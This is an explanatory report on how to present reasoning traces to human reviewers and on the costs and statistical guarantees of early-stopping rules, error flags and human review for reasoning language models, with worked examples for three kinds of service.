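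The kind of supporting material also matters when people check answers against a document. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared the document alone with two aids, a language model's explanation and a tool called TopK, which presumably lists the most relevant passages. People relied on the AI's answers more with the explanation, and less with TopK, than with the document alone. For answers that combined several pieces of information, accuracy was somewhat lower with either aid than with the document alone. Someone checking a list or a summary may need to read the source itself.

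Palod and colleagues cite work by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy in which confidence scores brought people's trust closer to the system's reliability but did not make their decisions more accurate, because people could not tell right from wrong answers that had the same score. They also cite Kim and colleagues, who found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, whereas sources and visible inconsistencies made them rely less on wrong ones. A deployer who already samples several answers could show reviewers where those answers disagree. Marking the uncertain passages within a trace might also help, but none of these experiments tested that.

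Trace viewers are meant to make the full text manageable. In *RETRACE*, Felder, Miller and colleagues (2025) had a language model divide DeepSeek-R1's traces into phases, such as defining the problem, finding a first solution and verifying it. Users see a one-sentence summary of each phase and can click through to the original text. Eighteen people each examined three traces, one as raw text and two in different versions of the viewer.

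People wrote better summaries of the model's strategy with the viewer than with raw text (median scores of 1.5 and 1 out of 2). Their estimates of the percentage of the trace spent on verification were typically within 0.3 points with the viewer and 14.6 with raw text, but the viewer showed them the percentage. They also found the task easier with the viewer, though it took them about as long.

The viewer did not help people judge whether the answer was right. Accuracy was 94.4 percent with raw text and 94.4 and 88.9 percent with the two versions of the viewer, or one or two mistakes among 18 people. The questions were easy to check without seeing any reasoning, so there was almost no room for improvement. The viewer has proved useful to people who need to understand what a model did, but this test gives no evidence that it helps them catch wrong answers.

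### Readers who can check the work

People who favor showing the reasoning reply that most participants in these experiments could not check it. An accountant given a tax estimate without the steps can only trust it or redo the whole calculation.

The exam study offers some evidence on this, because participants said how well they could solve each problem before they saw the answer.

| Judgments that were correct | Knew the answer | Might solve it with time | Could not solve it |
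|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 80.0% | 47.4% | 46.7% |
| Full trace | 63.6% | 61.7% | 58.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 79.2% | 51.8% | 57.0% |
| Argument for | 76.9% | 61.0% | 51.2% |
| Arguments for and against | 61.5% | 64.0% | 56.7% |

People who said they knew the answer did best with no reasoning, and the trace was most useful to people who didn't know it. This counts against the simplest form of the defenders' reply, though the left column probably rests on few judgments, since the researchers had chosen participants who would find the problems hard. A plausible explanation is that someone who already has an answer only needs to compare it with the model's, and reading a long trace might lead them to abandon a correct one. A trace is more useful to a reader who couldn't have found the solution but can follow it.

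None of these experiments isolated the skill of checking the steps, which is different from knowing the answer. A test of that skill would need specialists with enough time, wrong answers whose traces contain a mistake they could find, and a comparison group that sees only the answer. Until someone runs such a test, the reply is reasonable for work that can be checked line by line, such as mathematics and code. It is less convincing for medical or hiring decisions, where a reader can rarely verify each step from the text alone.

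### What to show each reader

The evidence doesn't favour one display for everyone. These suggestions follow from the results above, but no experiment has compared them as a set.

| Reader | Show first | Keep available |
|---|---|---|
| Cannot check the answer | The answer and the result of any outside check | Arguments for and against, if the reader has to decide |
| Can follow the steps | The answer with a complete, short derivation | The full trace |
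| Can solve the problem alone | The question, then the answer once the reader has attempted it | The derivation and sources |
| Knows facts the model lacks | The answer, with a list of the information the model used | The original records |
| Investigates failures | The full trace in a viewer, with the stopping point marked | The raw text and the log |

A short derivation only suits readers who will check it. If the model writes it after the answer, it resembles the one-sided argument that led people in the exam study to accept more wrong answers. The interface could show the button to approve the answer only after the reader has confirmed each step.

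Arguments for and against an answer also need some scrutiny. In one example from the exam study, DeepSeek-R1 had correctly solved an integral. The argument against its answer listed possible mistakes, such as getting −1 instead of 1 in an intermediate step, but none that R1 had made. Such doubts can apply to any answer. The argument would be more useful to readers if the model had to identify a specific faulty step or report that it found none.

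Readers who know something the model doesn't are the hardest to help. Participants in the hiring experiment knew which rating the model lacked and had already made their own decision, yet seeing the reasoning still moved them towards the model's recommendation. Listing the missing information may therefore not be enough. The interface could hide the reasoning until readers have recorded how the extra information affects their decision, though that also needs testing.

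A deployer can run such a test by mixing answers known to be right or wrong into the reviewers' normal work and randomly varying what the reviewers see. The results should show the share of wrong answers they catch separately from the share of right answers they accept. In the exam study, the trace helped only with right answers, which a single accuracy figure would have hidden.

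## What each policy costs and when it pays

Whether a policy pays depends mostly on the cost of a wrong answer, which varies far more between services than the price of tokens. A misfiled support message may cost a few cents, while wrong medical advice may lead to a death. All prices, wages and error costs used here are assumptions that deployers should replace with their own figures.

### The break-even cost of an error

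Stopping early saves tokens on every query and adds some wrong answers. If a rule saves *s* tokens per query at a price of *π* per token, and lowers accuracy by a fraction *d*, it pays only when an error costs less than

*V* = *sπ* / *d*.

In the comparison by Nguyen and colleagues, DEER lowered gpt-oss-20b's accuracy in mathematics and science from 82.4 to 77.3 percent, which adds 51 wrong answers per 1,000 queries. If we assume DEER saves 3,000 tokens per query at $10 per million, the deployer saves $30 per 1,000 queries, or $0.59 per extra wrong answer. At a wage of $30 an hour, $0.59 covers 71 seconds of work, so DEER loses money if someone needs longer than that to notice and fix each extra mistake.

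This calculation leaves out the checks. Dong, Qin and Shah (2026), in *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, give a fuller formula for a rule that stops at check *j*:

*c* = *B*ⱼ + (ℓ₁ + … + ℓⱼ) + *pS*,

*S* = [(*P* + *B*₁) + … + (*P* + *B*ⱼ)] + [(*P* + *B*₁) + … + (*P* + *B*ⱼ₋₁)].

*B*ₖ is the number of reasoning tokens at check *k*, ℓₖ is the length of the trial answer at that check, and *P* is the length of the prompt. *S* is the amount of text the software resends to the model, once for each trial answer and once each time the reasoning resumes. The price of this text relative to output tokens is *p*, which is zero on a server that reuses its stored results (the KV cache). Dong and colleagues put *p* at about 0.025 where a provider discounts cached text and 0.25 where it charges the ordinary input price.

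Suppose a rule cuts a 6,000-token trace to 3,000 tokens after ten evenly spaced checks, with a 200-token prompt and 15-token trial answers. The software resends 33,800 tokens in total. The table shows the break-even cost of an error at three assumed prices per million output tokens, with the same 5.1-point loss of accuracy.

| Cost of checks | Net tokens saved | At $2 | At $10 | At $30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
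| Ignored | 3,000 | $0.12 | $0.59 | $1.76 |
| Trial answers only (*p* = 0) | 2,865 | $0.11 | $0.56 | $1.69 |
| Discounted repeated text (*p* = 0.025) | 2,020 | $0.08 | $0.40 | $1.19 |
| Repeated text at full input price (*p* = 0.25) | −5,585 | never pays | never pays | never pays |

In the last row, checking uses so much compute that the rule nearly doubles the total. A deployer in this position can check less often or use a fixed limit, which needs only one forced answer.

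Dong and colleagues measured savings on GSM8K, where their procedure cut Qwen3-32B's tokens by 49 percent and lowered its accuracy from 96.8 to 94.3 percent. Per million requests, this saves about 460 million tokens and adds 25,000 wrong answers. At $10 per million tokens, the procedure saves money overall only if each added wrong answer costs less than about $0.18. This break-even cost is low because the traces were already short.

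The time saved can be worth more than the tokens saved. At 50 tokens a second, generating 3,000 fewer tokens saves a minute, which is worth $0.50 if the user earns $30 an hour and does nothing else while waiting. Adding that to the $0.03 saved on tokens raises the break-even cost in the first example from $0.59 to about $10. When Dong and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B on their own server, average response times fell roughly in line with the number of tokens. On MMLU-Pro, the slowest tenth of requests took more than 139 seconds with full reasoning, compared with 48 seconds under a fixed limit.

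### Comparing a rule with a fixed limit

Papers usually report a stopping rule's savings relative to full reasoning, but a deployer could also give every question the same token limit. Dong and colleagues compared such limits with LearnStop, a small classifier that uses eight features, including the confidence and stability of the trial answers. They tested both methods on 15 combinations of model and task, with the same target of losing at most 5 percent of all questions through stopping.

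The fixed limit saved 20.5 percent of tokens on average and LearnStop saved 22.7 percent. A policy that chose among four rules, each based on a single signal such as confidence or agreement, saved less than the fixed limit in 13 of the 15 combinations.

Fixed limits do well partly because they shorten every long trace, including those that would have ended in a wrong answer, where cutting loses no correct answers. LearnStop does better where answers settle at very different points, as they did for the Qwen3 models on mathematics problems. The following savings are for Qwen3-32B.

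| Price of repeated text | GSM8K, fixed limit | GSM8K, LearnStop | MMLU-Pro, fixed limit | MMLU-Pro, LearnStop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 33.6% | 50.6% | 33.4% | 19.2% |
| Discounted | 32.6% | 44.5% | 32.6% | 5.3% |
| Full input price | 23.6% | 0% | 25.5% | 0% |

A learned rule also needs training questions with known answers. For Qwen3-32B on GSM8K, it took 2,880 requests to save as many tokens as were used to generate the 500 training traces. That figure excludes the cost of finding the right answers. At an assumed $1 per label, the 500 labels cost $500. LearnStop saves about 159 more tokens per request than the fixed limit, or $0.0016 at $10 per million tokens. Recovering the cost of the labels would therefore take about 314,000 requests, so a service that expects fewer should probably use a fixed limit.

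### Selective answering and the risk–coverage curve

In selective answering, coverage is the share of answers that the deployer releases, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. If the deployer ranks *N* answers from most to least trusted and releases the first *k*, then

coverage = *k* / *N*, and risk = (wrong answers among the first *k*) / *k*.

Plotting risk against coverage for every *k* gives the risk–coverage curve. If the score is useful, risk is low at the left end of the curve, where the deployer releases only the most trusted answers, and rises to the model's ordinary error rate at full coverage.

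Suppose a model gets 800 of 1,000 answers right, and a flag catches 60 percent of the errors along with 15 percent of the right answers. The deployer sends 120 wrong and 120 right answers to review. Of the 760 answers released, 80 are wrong, so the error rate falls from 20 to 10.5 percent. The same flag becomes less efficient as the model improves:

| Accuracy before flagging | Answers flagged per 1,000 | Share of flagged answers that are wrong | Error rate after release | Reviews per error caught |
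|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 240 | 50% | 10.5% | 2 |
| 95% | 173 | 17% | 2.4% | 6 |
| 99% | 155 | 4% | 0.5% | 26 |

If each review costs $5, catching an error costs $10 in the first row and about $129 in the last, even if reviewers correct every error they see. Reviewers who keep finding nothing wrong may also become less attentive.

The flag in this example is close to one that Pandey and colleagues tested. Their two-stage policy first released every answer whose trace had no hedging, except for one model that had too few such traces. It then released the remaining answers that had an above-average SELFDOUBT score. In total, it released 70.7 percent of answers, and 89.7 percent of those were correct, compared with 80.5 percent of all answers when no flag was used. These figures imply that the policy held back about 63 percent of the errors and 21 percent of the right answers.

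If a score gives a reliable probability that an answer is wrong, the deployer can also use costs to set the threshold for review. If review always corrects errors, it saves money on average when the probability of an error times its cost exceeds the cost of the review. For example, if a review costs $5 and an error costs $100, it is worth reviewing any answer with more than a 5 percent chance of being wrong.

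### What each check costs

The accuracy and waiting times in this table come from Yu and colleagues, who developed TrAC. The dollar figures assume 6,000-token traces at $10 per million tokens and a five-minute review at $60 an hour.

| Check | Added cost per answer | Wait compared with one run | Errors among the most trusted 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | almost none | 1.00× | 29.6% |
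| SELFDOUBT | almost none | 1.00× | 18.4% |
| TrAC, stored results reused | under $0.001 | 1.02× | 9.3% |
| TrAC, trace processed again | $0.02 | 1.16× | 9.3% |
| Eight samples | $0.42 | 2.39× | 9.9% |
| Human review | $5 | minutes to days | depends on the reviewer |

Generating eight samples takes eight times as many tokens as generating one, but the wait grows by much less because the server can generate them in parallel. A deployer with spare capacity at night might accept the extra tokens, while one that pays by the token probably wouldn't. Two samples took 18 percent longer than one run and four took 58 percent longer, but neither ranked answers as well as TrAC.

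A human review costs as much as 83 traces, so it makes sense to run the cheap checks on every answer and have people review only the flagged ones. The delay depends more on the queue than on the review. If 240 answers arrive each day and reviewers can handle 200, the backlog grows by 40 a day.

Judging the answer without the trace is cheaper, because reading a 6,000-token trace would take about 18 minutes and add $18 to a $5 review.

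Storing traces costs very little, since a million traces of this length take up about 24 gigabytes as plain text. Monitoring them costs more, and would add $12 per 1,000 answers at the 20 percent overhead OpenAI estimated for its own system.

### When neither stopping nor flagging pays

This comparison combines the costs, totaled per 1,000 queries. It uses the accuracy of gpt-oss-20b with and without DEER, counts repeated text as free, and uses the detector that flags 60 percent of errors and 15 percent of right answers. Each review costs $5 and corrects any error.

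| Cost of one error | Full reasoning, release everything | Stop early, release everything | Full reasoning, review flagged answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | $78 | **$54** | $1,213 |
| $5 | **$940** | $1,167 | $1,558 |
| $100 | $17,660 | $22,732 | **$8,246** |

Stopping early is cheapest when an error costs less than $0.56, and human review is cheapest above about $11. In between, it is cheapest to let the model finish and release the answer without review. If reviewers miss half of the errors sent to them, the $11 threshold rises to about $22. An automatic check that costs cents could make flagging worthwhile in this middle range.

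### Setting a threshold and what a guarantee promises

To set a threshold, a deployer needs labelled questions that were not used to build the score. Choosing the loosest threshold that meets the target error rate on this sample favours thresholds that did well by luck. *Conformal Thinking* (Wang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) chose thresholds this way from 50 questions, and many gave error rates above the target on new questions.

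Risk-controlling methods add a safety margin for the size of the sample. Dong and colleagues use one called Learn-then-Test. For a threshold that loses *k* of *n* questions, it computes

*p*-value = Pr[Bin(*n*, α) ≤ *k*],

the chance of seeing so few losses if the true rate were α, the highest acceptable rate. The method accepts the threshold if this chance is at most 5 percent. With 200 questions and α = 5 percent, four losses give 0.026 and pass, while five give 0.062 and fail. A rule must therefore lose no more than 2 percent of this sample to earn a guarantee of 5 percent. With fewer than 59 questions, even a perfect record isn't enough.

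Testing many thresholds raises the chance of accepting a bad one by luck. Learn-then-Test avoids this by testing them in a fixed order, from the most cautious to the loosest, and stopping at the first failure. A deployer can use the same test for a flag by counting the wrong answers among those released.

Conformal prediction sets thresholds without assuming a particular distribution of scores, but some of its methods do assume that the error rate rises steadily as the threshold loosens. *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (2025) found that this assumption often failed in its early-exit tests. The method in *Conformal Thinking* relies on it, while Learn-then-Test doesn't.

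This guarantees, with 95 percent confidence, that the average loss on future questions of the same kind will be at most 5 percent. The guarantee doesn't apply to any single answer or group of users, so all the losses could fall on people who write in one language. In Dong and colleagues' version, it also covers only correct answers lost by stopping early, so a model that is wrong 40 percent of the time with full reasoning can meet the target and still be wrong at least that often.

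The guarantee also depends on new questions resembling those used to set the limits and thresholds. Dong and colleagues moved fixed limits and LearnStop thresholds from one task to another without adjusting them, and each method lost more than the 5 percent target in 18 of 44 cases. For Qwen3-8B, a fixed limit set on GSM8K lost 22.6 percent of the questions on MATH-500, and LearnStop, which adapts to each question, lost 21.6 percent. Moving from a task with longer traces to one with shorter traces was usually safe but gave up much of the possible saving. Setting the thresholds again on the new task brought the average loss below the target in all 44 cases.

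Wang and colleagues report that their error limits held when they moved between AIME and GPQA-Diamond. This is consistent with the failures, because a wide safety margin can keep errors within the limits despite some change in the data, even though the guarantee doesn't cover that change. A new model also needs fresh calibration.

A host can't tell from ordinary traffic how many correct answers early stopping loses, because the stopped traces were never finished. It can limit this uncertainty by letting a random sample of traces run to the end and comparing each early answer with the full one. When the two match, stopping loses nothing, so the rate of disagreement is an upper limit on the share of questions on which stopping loses a correct answer. The host can track this rate without labels and recalibrate the stopping rule when it rises.

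### Combining the policies

A host of an open-weight model could combine stopping and flagging as follows:

1. Force a trial answer at widely spaced checks, and stop if confidence is high and the last two answers agree.
2. Otherwise, let the model continue.
3. If it reaches the token limit without settling, force an answer but send it to review, retry with a higher limit, or refuse.
4. Test the answers from confident stops with a different kind of check, such as running code or looking up a source.
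5. Let a random sample run to the end, and store every trace with a record of how it stopped.

The fourth step uses a different kind of check because confidence is a weak flag for answers that have already passed a confidence threshold.

*Conformal Thinking* contains the closest test of this combination. Wang and colleagues stop a trace when confidence passes an upper threshold, and give up when it falls below a lower threshold that rises as the model writes:

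λ₋ = *l* + (*u* − *l*) / (1 + exp(−*c*(ω − *sB*))).

Here ω is the number of tokens written, *B* is the token limit, *l* and *u* are the threshold's lower and upper bounds, *c* sets how fast the threshold rises, and *s* sets when. With *l* = 0, *u* = 0.95, *c* = 0.001, *s* = 0.5 and a limit of 8,000 tokens, the model needs 11 percent confidence to continue at 2,000 tokens, 48 percent at 4,000 and 84 percent at 6,000. A model that keeps switching answers would fall below the threshold and stop well before the limit.

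The tests used Qwen3-8B on mixtures of questions it could and couldn't solve within the limit. When three quarters were solvable, the upper threshold produced most of the savings. When half or more were unsolvable, many traces never reached the upper threshold and ran to the limit. In those mixtures, adding the lower threshold saved tokens at similar accuracy.

These tests counted every question the model gave up on as wrong. A real service could pass those questions to a person or a stronger model, so the method might be worth more than its accuracy suggests. But those reviews would cost money, and the tests didn't measure the total cost. *BARS* (2026) extends the choice between answering and refusing to repeated sampling. It can answer, stop sampling early or refuse within a fixed budget, with a limit on how often it refuses wrongly.

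Each added threshold also uses up some of the evidence in the calibration sample. When Dong and colleagues added a hard token limit to LearnStop, the combination saved 5.5 points less on average than the better of the two methods alone, because they had to divide the permitted chance of error among six sets of candidates and tried only five lengths for the limit. A deployer with a few hundred labeled questions should therefore start with one stopping rule and one flag.

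### Settings for three services

These settings are starting points that follow from the assumed costs, and no experiment has tested them as a set.

| | High-volume classifier | Coding assistant | Medical question service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed cost of an error | $0.20 | $10 | $1,000 or more |
| Reasoning | None, or a fixed limit | Full for tool use, early stopping only while the developer waits | Full, with a generous limit |
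| Flag | Answer unsettled at the limit | Failed tests, or no answer at the limit | Everything at first |
| After a flag | Stronger model or a general queue | One retry, then the developer | Clinician, or refusal with a referral |
| Trace | Keep a sample | Keep with every tool action | Keep in full, with restricted access |

Suppose the classifier sorts support messages, and a fixed limit saves 500 tokens per message at $2 per million, or $0.001 per message. If each error costs $0.20, stopping can lower accuracy by at most half a percentage point without losing money. Using Learn-then-Test to guarantee a loss that small requires at least 598 labeled messages, with no loss on any of them. A service that handles a million messages a day would save $1,000 a day and could easily afford the labels, but a small service could not justify the effort.

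On code, PUMA saved 18 to 19 percent of tokens in its developers' tests. For a 6,000-token trace, that is about 1,100 tokens, or $0.011 at $10 per million. Its accuracy loss of 0.5 to 1.5 points costs $0.05 to $0.15 per task, so stopping early loses money on background work. It pays if a programmer earning $60 an hour is waiting for the answer, because the 22 seconds saved are worth $0.37.

In the medical service, a $5 review is worth its cost whenever an answer has more than a 0.5 percent chance of being wrong. Few automatic scores could establish whether an answer's risk is below that threshold, and in the clinical study of a diagnostic model, neither confidence nor entropy was associated with accuracy. The service should therefore have clinicians review every answer at first, and stop reviewing a type of question only after at least 598 consecutive answers of that type have proved correct.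 Questions about urgent symptoms should go straight to a referral, because even a correct answer may be useless after a day in the review queue.
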